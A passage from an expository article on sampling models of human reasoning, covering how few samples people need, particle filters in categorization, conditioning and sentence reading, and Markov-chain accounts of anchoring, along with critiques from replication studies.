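Fixing the number of samples in advance is inefficient. If someone plans to draw five and the first three all favour the bridge, the last two can't change the decision. Vul and colleagues therefore tried two other rules. One is to stop when either option leads by a set number of samples, and the other is to stop when either option has received a set number of votes. At p = 0.7, someone who waits for a lead of two picks the likelier option 84 percent of the time, about as often as someone who always draws five, but draws only 3.4 samples on average. Over many decisions, though, the best version of each rule used nearly the same average number of samples as the best fixed number and earned only slightly more, so the case for small samples doesn't depend on fixing the number in advance.

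With more options, one sample gives a smaller share of the possible benefit. If all sets of probabilities over 32 options are equally likely, guessing is right 3 percent of the time, one sample 6 percent and exact inference 13 percent. One sample gives less than a third of the improvement from guessing to exact inference, compared with two-thirds when there are two options. Vul and colleagues found that one sample was still best over a wide range of sampling times, but as the time per sample fell, the best number rose faster than with two options, reaching 75 in the cases they tried. For a given time per sample, the best number grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. Response times follow the same pattern, known as the Hick–Hyman law, so the analysis may also explain a finding unrelated to probability matching.

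Many decisions have a continuous range of answers, such as how hard to throw a ball of paper at a bin. If the bin is large and close, any sensible throw will land in it, so one sample is enough. Vul and colleagues' own assumptions cast doubt on their claim that careful aim is also pointless when the bin is hopelessly small and far away. However small the target, someone who aims at the mean of a bell-shaped posterior hits it about 41 percent more often than someone who aims at a single sample. If samples can be drawn quickly enough, the extra hits are worth the time.

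### When small samples fail

The argument is weakest for decisions that people make rarely and live with for years. Someone choosing a house will not face another such choice for a long time, so an extra hour of thought delays almost nothing of similar value. In the model, r is then very large, and so is the best number of samples. The same is true when one set of samples can inform many decisions. A rule for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones will guide every later walk in the woods, so the time spent finding a good rule benefits all of them.

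Rare disasters cause a different problem. The analysis assumes that every error is equally bad, but no saving of time could justify ignoring a disaster. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which a player spins a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and pulls the trigger. A player who imagines a single outcome will not imagine the gun firing five times in six, and even with five samples there is a 40 percent chance that none includes it. For a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a person would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of considering it.

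One remedy is to imagine high-stakes outcomes more often. Vul and colleagues suggest that this could explain why extreme events come to mind so easily, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops the idea into a theory of risky choice.

### Whether two samples are still Bayesian

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) draw the opposite conclusion from the same small numbers. They could reproduce the predictions in the 2006 study by assuming that each person knew only a couple of examples of each kind of event. They write that they would have treated sampling as a version of the Bayesian account if the data had required 20 samples per person. But they regard the explanations as "qualitatively distinct" because two samples are so far from a full distribution.

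Part of the dispute concerns what people know. A person who remembers only two films may give answers to a single question that are as variable as those of a person who knows the whole distribution of film earnings but draws only two samples from it. Repeated questions can separate them, because the first person always relies on the same two films, while the second can produce new values from across the distribution. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, used a procedure called iterated learning, in which a person's answer to one question determines the information in the next. If someone predicts that a film will earn $60 million, the next question might be about a film that has earned some smaller amount so far. The results contradicted the model in which people store only a few examples, and the researchers concluded that individuals know a fair amount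 about how everyday quantities vary.

That answers the claim that people know very little, but they may still use very little of what they know. Vul and colleagues reply that a person who draws one sample from the posterior is still using Bayesian inference, and may be using it as well as the available time allows. Someone who draws a single slip from the bag of weather possibilities will say "rain" 63 percent of the time, and if the evidence or the prior changes, that percentage will change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A simple habit, such as always repeating yesterday's forecast, would not respond to those changes in this way. Mozer and colleagues are still right that the full posterior describes the pattern of answers over many people or occasions, and that no single answer reflects all of it.

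The reply also assumes that people can draw samples from the posterior. Vul and colleagues count only exact, independent samples, and they accept that producing one may take a long calculation. A Markov chain, for example, may need many steps before its starting point stops affecting the samples. If each step takes time, a person may do best to stop before the sample is exact, and the answer will then be biased towards the starting point.

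## Updating beliefs as observations arrive: particle filters and order effects

Much of what people learn reaches them one piece at a time. A particle filter suits this kind of learning because it carries a small set of hypotheses, called particles, from one observation to the next instead of recalculating the whole posterior. But any hypothesis missing from the set is lost, so the order of the evidence affects the answer, even when the ideal answer is the same for every order.

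### The Rational Model of Categorization

Anderson's clustering model of how people learn categories, the Rational Model of Categorization, poses such a problem. It does not fix the number of clusters in advance. When the i-th object arrives, its prior probability of joining an existing cluster of M objects is

cM / [(1 − c) + c(i − 1)]

and its prior probability of starting a new cluster is

(1 − c) / [(1 − c) + c(i − 1)]

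The coupling probability c sets how readily objects are grouped together. If c is 0.5, the two expressions reduce to M/i and 1/i. A ninth object then joins a cluster of six with probability 6/9, joins a cluster of two with probability 2/9, and starts its own with probability 1/9, so large clusters tend to grow larger.

The object's features then count as evidence. In the simplest version, if v of the n objects in a cluster are black, the chance that a new member is black is (v + 1)/(n + 2). The model treats a category label as one more feature, so it predicts a label the same way it predicts a colour.

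The rule places objects one at a time, but their order doesn't affect the probability of the final grouping. For example, c could be 0.5 and the final grouping could have A and B together and C alone. If the objects arrive as A, B, C, then B joins A with probability 1/2 and C starts a cluster with probability 1/3. If they arrive as A, C, B, then C starts a cluster with probability 1/2 and B joins A with probability 1/3. The product is 1/6 both times. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

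The statistician Radford Neal pointed out in 1998 that Anderson's rule is identical to the one in the Dirichlet process mixture model, a standard tool for finding clusters when their number is unknown. Anderson had arrived at the rule independently. The mixture model's usual parameter, α, equals (1 − c)/c. Sanborn and colleagues realised that this equivalence let psychologists use the algorithms statisticians had already developed for the mixture model, including particle filters.

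### One particle, then two

Suppose A is a large black circle, B a small black circle and C a small white circle. B shares two features with each of the others, while A and C share only their shape. With c at 0.5, exact inference gives the grouping of all three together a probability of 31 percent, the highest of any grouping.

Now let the objects arrive in the order A, C, B, and let the learner use a single particle. A starts a cluster. When C arrives, the learner compares two options by multiplying the prior by the probability of C's shape, colour and size:

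C joins A: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037

C starts a new cluster: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0625

Dividing each by their sum gives 37 and 63 percent. The learner picks one option at random with those probabilities. Suppose it keeps C apart. When B arrives, it can join A (35 percent), join C (35 percent) or start its own cluster (30 percent).

None of these options puts all three objects together. The learner lost the most probable grouping when C arrived and cannot recover it, because each step only adds an object to the groupings already in the set. The learner placed C on the evidence of A alone and never reconsiders that choice after seeing B, so early observations weigh too much.

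A learner with two particles starts both with A alone. When C arrives, the learner draws two groupings, and there is a 61 percent chance that at least one puts C with A. Suppose one does and the other doesn't. The learner can add B to the first grouping in two ways and to the second in three, so all five possible groupings are available again. The learner draws two of the five according to their probabilities, regardless of which particle they came from. About half the time, both draws come from the same particle, and the other particle's grouping is lost. Such losses become rarer as the number of particles grows.

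Anderson's own algorithm works like the filter with one particle, except that it always takes the most probable option. The table gives the percent chance of ending with each grouping.

| Grouping | Exact, any order | One particle, order A, B, C | One particle, order A, C, B | Anderson, order A, B, C | Anderson, order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 31 | 33 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| A with B | 21 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 50 |
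| B with C | 21 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 50 |
| A with C | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All separate | 17 | 16 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The 50s come from a tie, which is broken at random. A single run of the one-particle filter gives the learner one grouping, which may be poor, but over many runs the proportions stay close to the exact posterior. With Anderson's algorithm, the order of the observations determines the grouping, except when there is a tie.

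### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, can undo earlier choices. It starts with all the objects in some grouping, takes one out, and puts it back at random with probabilities that depend on where the others are. It then does the same with each of the other objects in turn. If A and B are together and C is alone, C has a 60 percent chance of joining them when its turn comes. After enough rounds, the sampler visits each grouping in proportion to its posterior probability. For a similar three-object example, Sanborn and colleagues ran 101,000 rounds, discarded the first 1,000 and kept every tenth. The result was nearly indistinguishable from the exact posterior, as was the result from a particle filter with 100 particles.

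A Gibbs sampler needs all the objects from the start and has to begin again when a new one arrives. It might suit someone sorting a pile of objects on a table, but it fits most category experiments badly because people see the objects one at a time and have to respond to each. Anderson wanted an algorithm that could make a prediction at any moment and that assigned each object to a single cluster, as he thought people do. His own algorithm and the one-particle filter meet both requirements.

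A particle filter's inability to revisit earlier decisions can even help. In *Learning distributions as they come*, Kleinschmidt (2018) simulated learners who had to discover from unlabelled sounds that English has two categories, /b/ and /p/. With a very strong prior preference for few clusters, a filter with many particles settled on two almost every time, while the Gibbs sampler often failed to. With a weaker preference, the filter kept adding clusters as more sounds arrived and could not go back to fewer. Kleinschmidt did not compare either algorithm with human learners, so the simulations show only that limited memory can be an advantage under the right prior.

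### The order experiment

In an experiment that Anderson reported in 1990, Anderson and Matessa showed 40 people 16 objects, each with four two-valued features. Every combination of values appeared once, so no two features were correlated across the whole set. But for half of the people, the first two features always had the same value in the first eight objects and different values in the last eight. For the other half, the last two features followed this pattern. Afterwards, everyone saw all 16 objects on a sheet of paper and divided them into two groups of eight.

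A learner who relied too much on the early objects should divide them by one of the two features that had agreed at first. Of the 20 people who saw the first two features agree, 11 did this, as did 14 of the 20 who saw the last two agree, for a total of 25 of 40 (62.5 percent).

Sanborn and colleagues ran the algorithms on the same two sequences and matched each final grouping to the most similar of the four single-feature divisions. By this measure, an algorithm with no order effect should score about 50 percent.

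| | Expected order effect |
|---|---|
| People | 62.5% |
| Anderson's algorithm | 100% |
| One particle | 63% |
| 100 particles | 52% |

The one-particle filter matches people almost exactly, but 40 people are too few for the match to mean much. A 95 percent confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 47 to 76 percent. This excludes Anderson's algorithm and includes both filters. Sanborn and colleagues call the human effect significant without naming a test. If everyone had chosen one of the four features at random, a result at least this far from 20 would still occur about 15 percent of the time. (People could also divide the objects in other ways, which would make 25 more impressive.)

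The strength of an order effect also depends on more than the number of particles. Sanborn and colleagues got about the same effect from 100 particles when they squared the probabilities before drawing, which favours the most probable groupings. They conclude that their simulations do little to determine the number of particles. Statisticians often add a rejuvenation step, which randomly changes the particles so that lost hypotheses can reappear, but Sanborn and colleagues left it out to keep the algorithm simple.

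### Outliers and individual learners

The one-particle filter has a clearer advantage in explaining how individuals learn exceptions. Smith and Minda (1998) taught people two categories of objects with six binary features. Members of one category had mostly 0s and members of the other mostly 1s, but each category contained an outlier that looked like a member of the other. People misclassified the outliers at first and later got them right, but they switched at different times.

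With its best-fitting settings, Anderson's algorithm also produces this improvement on average, but not in any single run. The outlier goes into whichever cluster is most probable when it first appears. The next time it appears, that cluster already contains a copy of it, so it fits even better. In 100 runs for each experiment, the first placement perfectly predicted all the later ones. The average shifts only because the order of the objects varies between runs.

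A one-particle filter can't move the first copy of the outlier either, but it places each new copy at random. Eventually a copy may start its own cluster, which then attracts further copies, and the learner begins to answer correctly. The filter fitted the data better than Anderson's algorithm at all 80 combinations of settings that Sanborn and colleagues tried, and at 76 of the 80 when they looked at the outliers alone.

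In older experiments the filter had no such advantage. In one by Medin and Schaffer, the correlation between predictions and people's ratings was 0.95 for Anderson's algorithm, 0.93 for 100 particles and 0.90 for one. For a set of colour categories, all three correlations were 0.97 or 0.98. On six category problems of increasing difficulty, the best squared error was 0.24 for one particle and 0.31 for Anderson's algorithm, although other researchers had earlier reported 0.182 for Anderson's. When Sanborn and colleagues reran the algorithm with those researchers' settings, they got 0.32. Two clusters were sometimes so nearly tied that the choice between them depended on how precisely the computer stored the numbers. People's category judgments seem unlikely to depend on differences that small.

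### Sudden learning in animals

In conditioning experiments, animals learn that a signal predicts food. Averaged over many pigeons, the rate of pecking at the signal rises smoothly, as a Bayesian model would predict for a learner who gathers evidence gradually. But Gallistel and colleagues showed in 2004 that an individual bird typically starts pecking quite suddenly, sometimes within a single trial, and that its pecking rate then goes up and down indefinitely.

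Daw and Courville, in *The pigeon as particle filter*, propose that each animal has one guess about how strongly the signal predicts food and treats that guess as certain until the next trial. In their model, the true strength usually drifts a little between trials but occasionally jumps to a new value. If food arrives when the animal expected none, a jump becomes the more likely explanation, and the animal's new guess is close to what just happened. Simulated animals learned abruptly and at different times, so their average rose smoothly. The spread of their learning speeds closely matched that of real pigeons.

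The model needed the jumps as well as the single particle. When Daw and Courville removed the jumps, individual learning became slow and smooth. The explanation therefore depends on both an assumption about what animals believe and a limit on computation. Daw and Courville allow, however, that the jumps may stand in for the resampling that a filter with many particles would do, rather than represent a belief.

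The model also accounts for backward blocking, which had seemed to require a full posterior. Learners see a light and a tone together followed by food, and later the tone alone followed by food. They then expect food less after the light, as if they had worked out that the tone was responsible. The simulation produces this effect on average without any individual making that inference. After the first stage, some simulated learners credit the light and others the tone. When the tone alone brings food, those who credit the light are surprised and tend to draw new guesses, while the others keep theirs, so the average expectation of food after the light falls.

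If this is right, backward blocking should be strongest in individuals who gave the tone little credit at first. Daw and Courville say this would be easy to test, but they don't report a test. They also don't defend the extreme claim that animals never keep track of uncertainty, and they think never doing so would be highly maladaptive.

### Changing environments

Particle filters were originally designed to track something that changes, such as a moving target. In *Final Report for AFOSR Grant*, Steyvers and Brown describe a change-detection experiment in which some people adjusted too slowly and missed short-term trends. They could model most of the differences between people by varying the number of particles and the prior belief about how often changes occur. In *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009) had people choose repeatedly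 between options that changed over time. A simple particle filter again accounted for most of the individual differences.

Someone who is slow to notice a change may have too few particles to include the right hypothesis, or may think that changes are rare. These fits do not show which explanation is correct.

### Win-stay, lose-sample

A learner can also hold one hypothesis at a time and still return to those it dropped. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison, Gopnik and Griffiths, 2014) describes a learner who keeps the current hypothesis if it explains the new evidence well, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior. In one version, the chance of keeping a hypothesis equals the probability of the new evidence under that hypothesis.

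In the weather example, imagine that before looking outside, 80 of 100 people guess sun, 19 guess rain and 1 guesses fire. When they see grey clouds, 24 of them on average keep their guesses. These 24 are divided in the proportions of the posterior, because each person keeps their guess with a probability equal to its likelihood. The other 76 draw new guesses from the posterior, so the whole group matches it exactly.

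The group's answers therefore look ideal after every observation, while each person's answers tend to repeat. Bonawitz and colleagues asked preschool children and adults for their beliefs after each new piece of evidence about what made a toy or machine work, and found that both answered in ways consistent with the rule. Unlike a particle filter, the rule lets people return to a hypothesis they had abandoned. But it requires them to remember the earlier evidence, or something equivalent, and to draw a sample from the full posterior whenever they switch. Drawing that sample is difficult, and the rule makes it less frequent but doesn't explain how people do it.

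### Misread sentences

Readers also have to interpret a sentence before they have seen all of it. Levy, Reali and Griffiths, in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*, use the example "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." Most readers take "brought" as the main verb and are confused when they reach "tripped". The sentence is grammatical, because it can mean that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. An ideal reader would keep both interpretations available and recover at once.

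In Levy and colleagues' model, each particle is a partial grammatical analysis of the sentence. With 20 particles, 83 percent of runs still had a workable analysis at "kitchen", but only 17 percent had one at "tripped". In the other runs, every particle with the right analysis had disappeared earlier.

The model can also explain "digging in", the finding that a misreading becomes harder to correct the longer it lasts. For example, "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true" is harder to understand than "Tom heard the gossip wasn't true". Each extra word adds a round of sampling, and the analysis with fewer particles may be lost in any round, even if the word favours neither analysis.

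Levy and colleagues asked 32 people to rate the difficulty of such sentences, along with versions made unambiguous by adding "that" or a comma. They rated the long ambiguous sentences hardest and the short unambiguous ones easiest. The model also implies that length should add more difficulty to the ambiguous versions. This was true of sentences like the one about Tom. The evidence was weaker for sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", because the difference was reliable across people but not across sentences. An ideal reader might also show some of the effect, because objects tend to be longer than subjects in English, so a long phrase after "heard" is weak evidence that it is the object.

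*Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) shows that digging in should occur even when readers never lose the right analysis completely. The paper measures difficulty by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's predicted probability. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 under the right analysis and 0.004 under the wrong one, and a reader has one particle on each. The predicted probability is 0.252, and the surprisal is 2.0 bits. If an uninformative word comes first, the reader resamples, and half the time only one analysis survives. Surprisal is then 1 bit if the right one survived and 8 bits if the wrong one did. The average over many readers rises to 3.2 bits, and a second uninformative word raises it to 3.9. The average predicted probability is still 0.252, but because surprisal is logarithmic, losing the right analysis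 adds 6 bits while losing the wrong one removes only 1.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy prove that such resampling never lowers average surprisal, and raises it whenever the particles still predict different next words. Their approximations and simulations show that the increase is largest when readers favour the wrong analysis, and is roughly inversely proportional to the number of particles. This could help explain why surprisal estimates from large language models, which generally predict reading times well, understate the difficulty of misleading sentences. However, the paper reports no new reading experiment. Dynamical systems models, in which the leading interpretation strengthens itself over time, also predict digging in, so the effect alone can't establish that readers use particles. *The Plausibility of Sampling as an Algorithmic Theory of Sentence Processing* adds that a filter with a fixed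 number of particles draws the same number of samples at every word, so its running time doesn't directly explain why surprising words take longer to read.

### Particles and working memory

If particles are hypotheses that a person holds in mind, people with more working memory should have more particles. *Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?* (Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to two findings. People with higher working memory scores make fewer errors when learning new categories, and are better at switching to a different way of sorting the same objects when an experimenter tells them to.

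Each particle in their model is a set of rules for sorting objects, and the model includes a rejuvenation step. In simulations, more particles led to faster learning, though the gain was small beyond about 20. The number of particles had a larger effect on switching. An instruction to switch makes different rules more probable, but the learner can adopt them at once only if some particle already contains them. The simulated learner often failed to switch at all with 20 particles but rarely failed with 100.

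The stronger test is whether the number of particles that best fits a person correlates with their working memory capacity. Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues (2019), in *Why Higher Working Memory Capacity May Help You Learn*, found that it did for switching but not for category learning. The simulations had shown that particle number could produce both group findings, but the individual fits give no evidence that it does so for category learning.

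There are reasons to doubt that particles correspond literally to items in working memory. A common estimate of working memory capacity is about four items, whereas these models use anything from one particle to several hundred. A particle may also be a grouping of 16 objects or a partial analysis of a sentence, and neither is obviously one item. Levy and colleagues note that the same number of particles can work better with some ways of representing a sentence than with others. Therefore, 20 particles in one model can't be compared directly with 20 in another.

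### Deriving the number from costs

Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, asked whether using only a few particles could be the best choice once memory and effort are taken into account. He generated objects from Anderson's model and had simulated learners guess a hidden feature of each new object, with 1 point for a correct guess. For comparison, he included a simple learner that guessed at random about unfamiliar objects and used past frequencies for familiar ones. The table shows average points per guess, before any deduction for memory and effort.

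| Learner | After 3 objects | After 8 objects | After 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.654 |
| 1 particle | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| 2 particles | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.629 |
| 5 particles | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.642 |
| 10 particles | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.662 |
| Anderson's algorithm | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.656 |

Ten particles are always best if there is no penalty for using more, but the gains are small. Icard tentatively concludes that with a reasonable penalty the best number lies between one and five. He did not measure the penalty, and the best number depends heavily on it. If each extra particle subtracts 0.01 points, the best of these filters has two particles after 3 or 8 objects and one after 30. If each subtracts 0.001, the best has five after 3 objects and ten after 8 or 30.

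A penalty on memory also can't explain why people would use one particle instead of Anderson's algorithm, which stores only one grouping as well and earns more in all three columns. So Icard has to assume that always finding the most probable option takes more effort than choosing with some randomness. With a higher coupling probability of 0.75, one particle did better than Anderson's algorithm even without any penalties, because random choices sometimes let it recover from a misleading start.

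In a separate simulation of varied decisions, Icard compared learners that always drew the same number of samples with one that drew more when each sample took fewer points off its score. The flexible learner averaged 68.5 points after a deduction for deciding how many samples to draw, compared with 67.4 for the best fixed number. If people adjust like this, the number of particles will vary with the task as well as the person, which may be one reason working memory predicted that number for switching but not for learning.

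## Adjusting an estimate from a starting point: Markov chains and anchoring

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the actual percentage. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, the median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

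Psychologists call the starting number an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people begin at the anchor, adjust towards what they know, and stop too soon. The anchor can also come from a person's own first thoughts. The median estimate of 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 was 512, but it was 2,250 when the numbers were in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there.

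Markov chain Monte Carlo gives a precise meaning to the vague idea of mentally "adjusting" an estimate. Each new sample is a small modification of the last, so early samples stay close to the starting point.

### The Metropolis algorithm

The Metropolis algorithm is one of the simplest forms of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Someone using it holds one value at a time and repeats three operations:

1. Propose a small random change to the current value.
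2. Compare the probability of the new value with that of the current one.
3. Accept the new value if it is more probable. If it is less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise keep the current value.

Suppose a person has these beliefs about the percentage of African countries:

| Percentage | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
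| Probability | 0.4% | 5.4% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5.4% | 0.4% |

The person starts at 65 and is equally likely to consider moving up or down by 10. They always accept a move to 55, because 55 is more probable than 65. They accept a move to 75 only 3 percent of the time, because 75 is only 3 percent as probable as 65. At 45, they accept a move back to 55 about 22 percent of the time.

The person never needs to add up the probabilities of all the possible answers. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) explains that the algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so the sum at the bottom of Bayes' rule cancels out. The person also has to accept some less probable values, because otherwise they would reach 35 and stay there. With the Metropolis rule, they eventually spend 40 percent of their steps at 35, 24 percent at 45, and so on, in proportion to how probable they believe each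 value is.

This takes time, though. The next table shows the average value for many people who all have the beliefs above but start at different ends.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 65 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 51 | 44 | 39 | 37 |
| Start at 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 26 | 31 | 33 |

Statisticians call this early period burn-in and discard the samples from it, as Sanborn and colleagues did with the first 1,000 rounds of their Gibbs sampler. A person with time for only five steps has only these early samples to report. The averages after five steps are close to the wheel-of-fortune results only because of the invented numbers, but they show how two groups with identical beliefs can give very different answers.

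### Choosing the number of steps

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, test a model in which people estimate quantities with a chain of this kind, starting from the anchor. The model is resource-rational, because people take the number of steps t that minimizes

expected error cost after t steps + t × cost of a step

The bias shrinks geometrically, meaning each step removes a similar fraction of the remaining bias. (Strictly, this is true of an upper limit on the bias.) The first steps therefore remove much more bias than later ones, although every step takes the same time.

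In a simplified example, a person's estimate starts 20 units from the value they would reach with unlimited time. Each step leaves 80 percent of the remaining gap, and each unit of error adds a penalty of 1.

| Steps | Remaining bias | Total cost, steps cost 1 | Total cost, steps cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 13.24 | 16.24 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 12.19 | 16.19 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 11.55 | 16.55 |
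| 6 | 5.2 | 11.24 | 17.24 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 11.19 | 18.19 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 11.36 | 19.36 |

If the penalty for each step is 1, the person does best to take seven steps and accept a bias of 4.2. If the penalty is 2, four steps are best, and the bias is 8.2. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias, so another step is worth taking only while the bias is more than five times the penalty.

The example leaves out variance. Even after burn-in, a single sample usually misses the centre of the person's beliefs, and further steps don't reduce that error.

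A person also can't measure the gap, because that would require knowing where the chain will end up. In the model, people therefore choose the number of steps in advance, based on what works best on average for that kind of problem. Because that number is fixed, the bias grows in proportion to the distance from the anchor. Seven steps from a start 40 units away leave a bias of 8.4, twice as much as before. Someone who could see the gap would take ten steps instead and finish with a bias of 4.3.

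### Ten findings about anchors

The modellers simulated ten findings from earlier experiments. They asked new participants for their beliefs about the quantities in those experiments, then fitted the model's step sizes and cost parameters to the published results. In the table, "adjustment" is how far the estimate moves from the anchor, as a percentage of the distance from the anchor to the correct value.

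| Finding | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors supplied by the experimenter bias estimates | 48% of the distance between a high and a low anchor remains | 53% remains |
| Anchors that people think of themselves bias estimates | 81% adjustment | 81% adjustment |
| Memorizing eight letters reduces adjustment | From 101% to 72% | From 102% to 83% |
| More extreme anchors have more effect | Estimates rise in a straight line | Same, but too high for the largest anchor |
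| Uncertainty increases anchoring | Correlation of −0.68 between confidence and anchoring | Correlation of 0.59 between uncertainty and anchoring |
| Knowledge protects against a high anchor | Only less knowledgeable people are affected | Less knowledgeable: from about 45 to 252. More knowledgeable: from 185 to 163 |
| Payment for accuracy helps with self-generated anchors but not supplied ones | 33% more adjustment, against no reliable change | From 66% to 78%, against no change from 44% |
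| Warnings about the bias show the same difference | Reliable increase only for self-generated anchors | Increases of 30 and 12.5 percentage points |
| Payment helps more when people are told which way to adjust | Effect 21% larger | Effect 6% larger |
| Payment helps more when the anchor is implausible | Larger adjustments only from implausible anchors | 17.8 units more, against 0.8 for plausible anchors |

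Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich had concluded from the results on payment that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves, such as water's normal boiling point when estimating its boiling point on Mount Everest. They thought supplied anchors worked through some other process. In the model, both kinds of anchor work the same way, and payment has different effects because people know more about some quantities than others.

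The person who started at 65 had fairly precise beliefs, so nearly every accepted step led towards 35, and the first step moved the estimate an average of 4.8 points closer. If the spread of those beliefs were three times as wide, 75 would be 68 percent as probable as 65, so the person would often accept a step in the wrong direction. The first step would then move the estimate only 1.6 points closer on average. Payment may persuade such a person to take more steps, but many of them would cancel each other out.

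The new participants' beliefs support this explanation. The spread of their beliefs was typically about 22 percent of their best guess for questions with self-generated anchors, compared with 47 percent for questions with supplied anchors. The explanation also covers the effect of telling people which way to adjust, because people who know that the answer is below the anchor reject every proposal above it.

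This is an elegant way to unify the findings, but the numerical fits are less impressive than the table suggests. The fitted number of steps ranges from 5 to 1,000 across the experiments, and the average step size from 0.01 to 488 units. The modellers reply that many small steps can have the same effect as a few large ones, and that the qualitative effects follow from the structure of the model. Some of the fitted values are still hard to believe. The model can explain why memorizing eight letters reduced adjustment only if the penalty for each step rises more than a thousandfold. The model also predicted that payment would reduce anchoring by 42 percent in the experiment where some people were told which way to adjust, but the actual reduction was 8 percent.

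A more serious problem is that some of the ten findings may not be real. In *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022) ran three replications with 653 people. They found strong anchoring, but no evidence that memory load or warnings changed it for either kind of anchor. A 2021 replication recorded in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also failed to find that warnings increased adjustment from self-generated anchors. The model reproduces the original effects of load and warnings, but this is therefore weak evidence for it. If the load effect keeps failing to replicate, that would count against the model, which predicts that people will adjust less when thinking becomes harder.

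### Predicting when a bus will leave

Lieder and colleagues tested the trade-off between time and accuracy more directly. They showed people the timetable for a bus route, its actual departure times on ten workdays, and the time a passenger reached the stop. People then clicked on a timeline to predict when the passenger would depart.

Each prediction started with 100 points. In some conditions people lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in some they lost 30 points for each second they took. Everyone completed all four combinations of having or not having each penalty. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first experiment and analysed the 24 who showed they understood the task.

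In the second experiment, people first said whether the passenger would depart before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. The anchor was 3 minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. The researchers analysed data from 43 of the 60 people.

| Condition | Relative adjustment, no anchor supplied | Relative adjustment, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No costs | 43.6% | 30.0% |
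| Error cost only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time cost only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both costs | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for time taken, as the model predicts. Contrary to Epley and Gilovich's theory, this was also true when the experimenter supplied the anchor. But each penalty had only two levels, so the experiments can't show whether people adjust the number of steps gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of answering.

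The percentages are also a doubtful measure of anchoring. The researchers calculated them from how steeply people's predictions rose with the actual departure times. These times varied at random, so even an ideal forecaster's predictions would be too late when the bus happened to leave early and too early when it left late. The forecaster would therefore score below 100 percent even without an anchor.

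The differences between conditions are more informative, because chance delays affected all of them. But careless clicking would also make the predictions rise less steeply, and people had little reason to be careful when errors carried no penalty.

The second experiment gives another reason for doubt. In the researchers' example timetable, the buses are 20 minutes apart, so the high and low anchors would be too. If people had started from the anchors and adjusted about 30 percent of the way to the actual times, their average predictions after high and low anchors should have differed by about 14 minutes. The averages were 12.1 and 10.0, a difference of about 2 minutes. People responded sensibly to the costs, and the anchors had some effect, but most probably didn't start from the anchor and adjust only 30 percent of the way.

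### Testing the effect of time

If people stop adjusting too early, a shorter deadline should leave their answers closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total and found no effect of time in any of them.

Two of the studies are hard to interpret because they did not find ordinary anchoring. The other two found large anchoring effects. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and their estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low ones. The difference was 1,629 kilometres for people with a time limit and 1,507 for people without one, a gap well within the range of chance. In the other, 368 people answered standard anchoring questions. Those with a time limit took an average of 4.2 seconds and the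 others 9.9 seconds, but anchoring was not reliably stronger in the faster group.

Defenders of the Markov chain model have several possible replies. If a step takes a fraction of a second, 4 seconds may be enough for all the steps a person would want to take. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that people may adjust faster under pressure instead of stopping earlier. Extra steps should also achieve little when people are very unsure which way to adjust.

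That last reply does not work for the river study, because the researchers told people whether each river was longer or shorter than its anchor. But the river study can't exclude a small effect of time. Röseler and colleagues also object that the bus task differs so much from ordinary anchoring tasks that its results may not concern anchoring. Together, the experiments show that costs affect how carefully people estimate, but they don't show that unfinished adjustment causes ordinary anchoring.

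### Hints, memories and distorted scales

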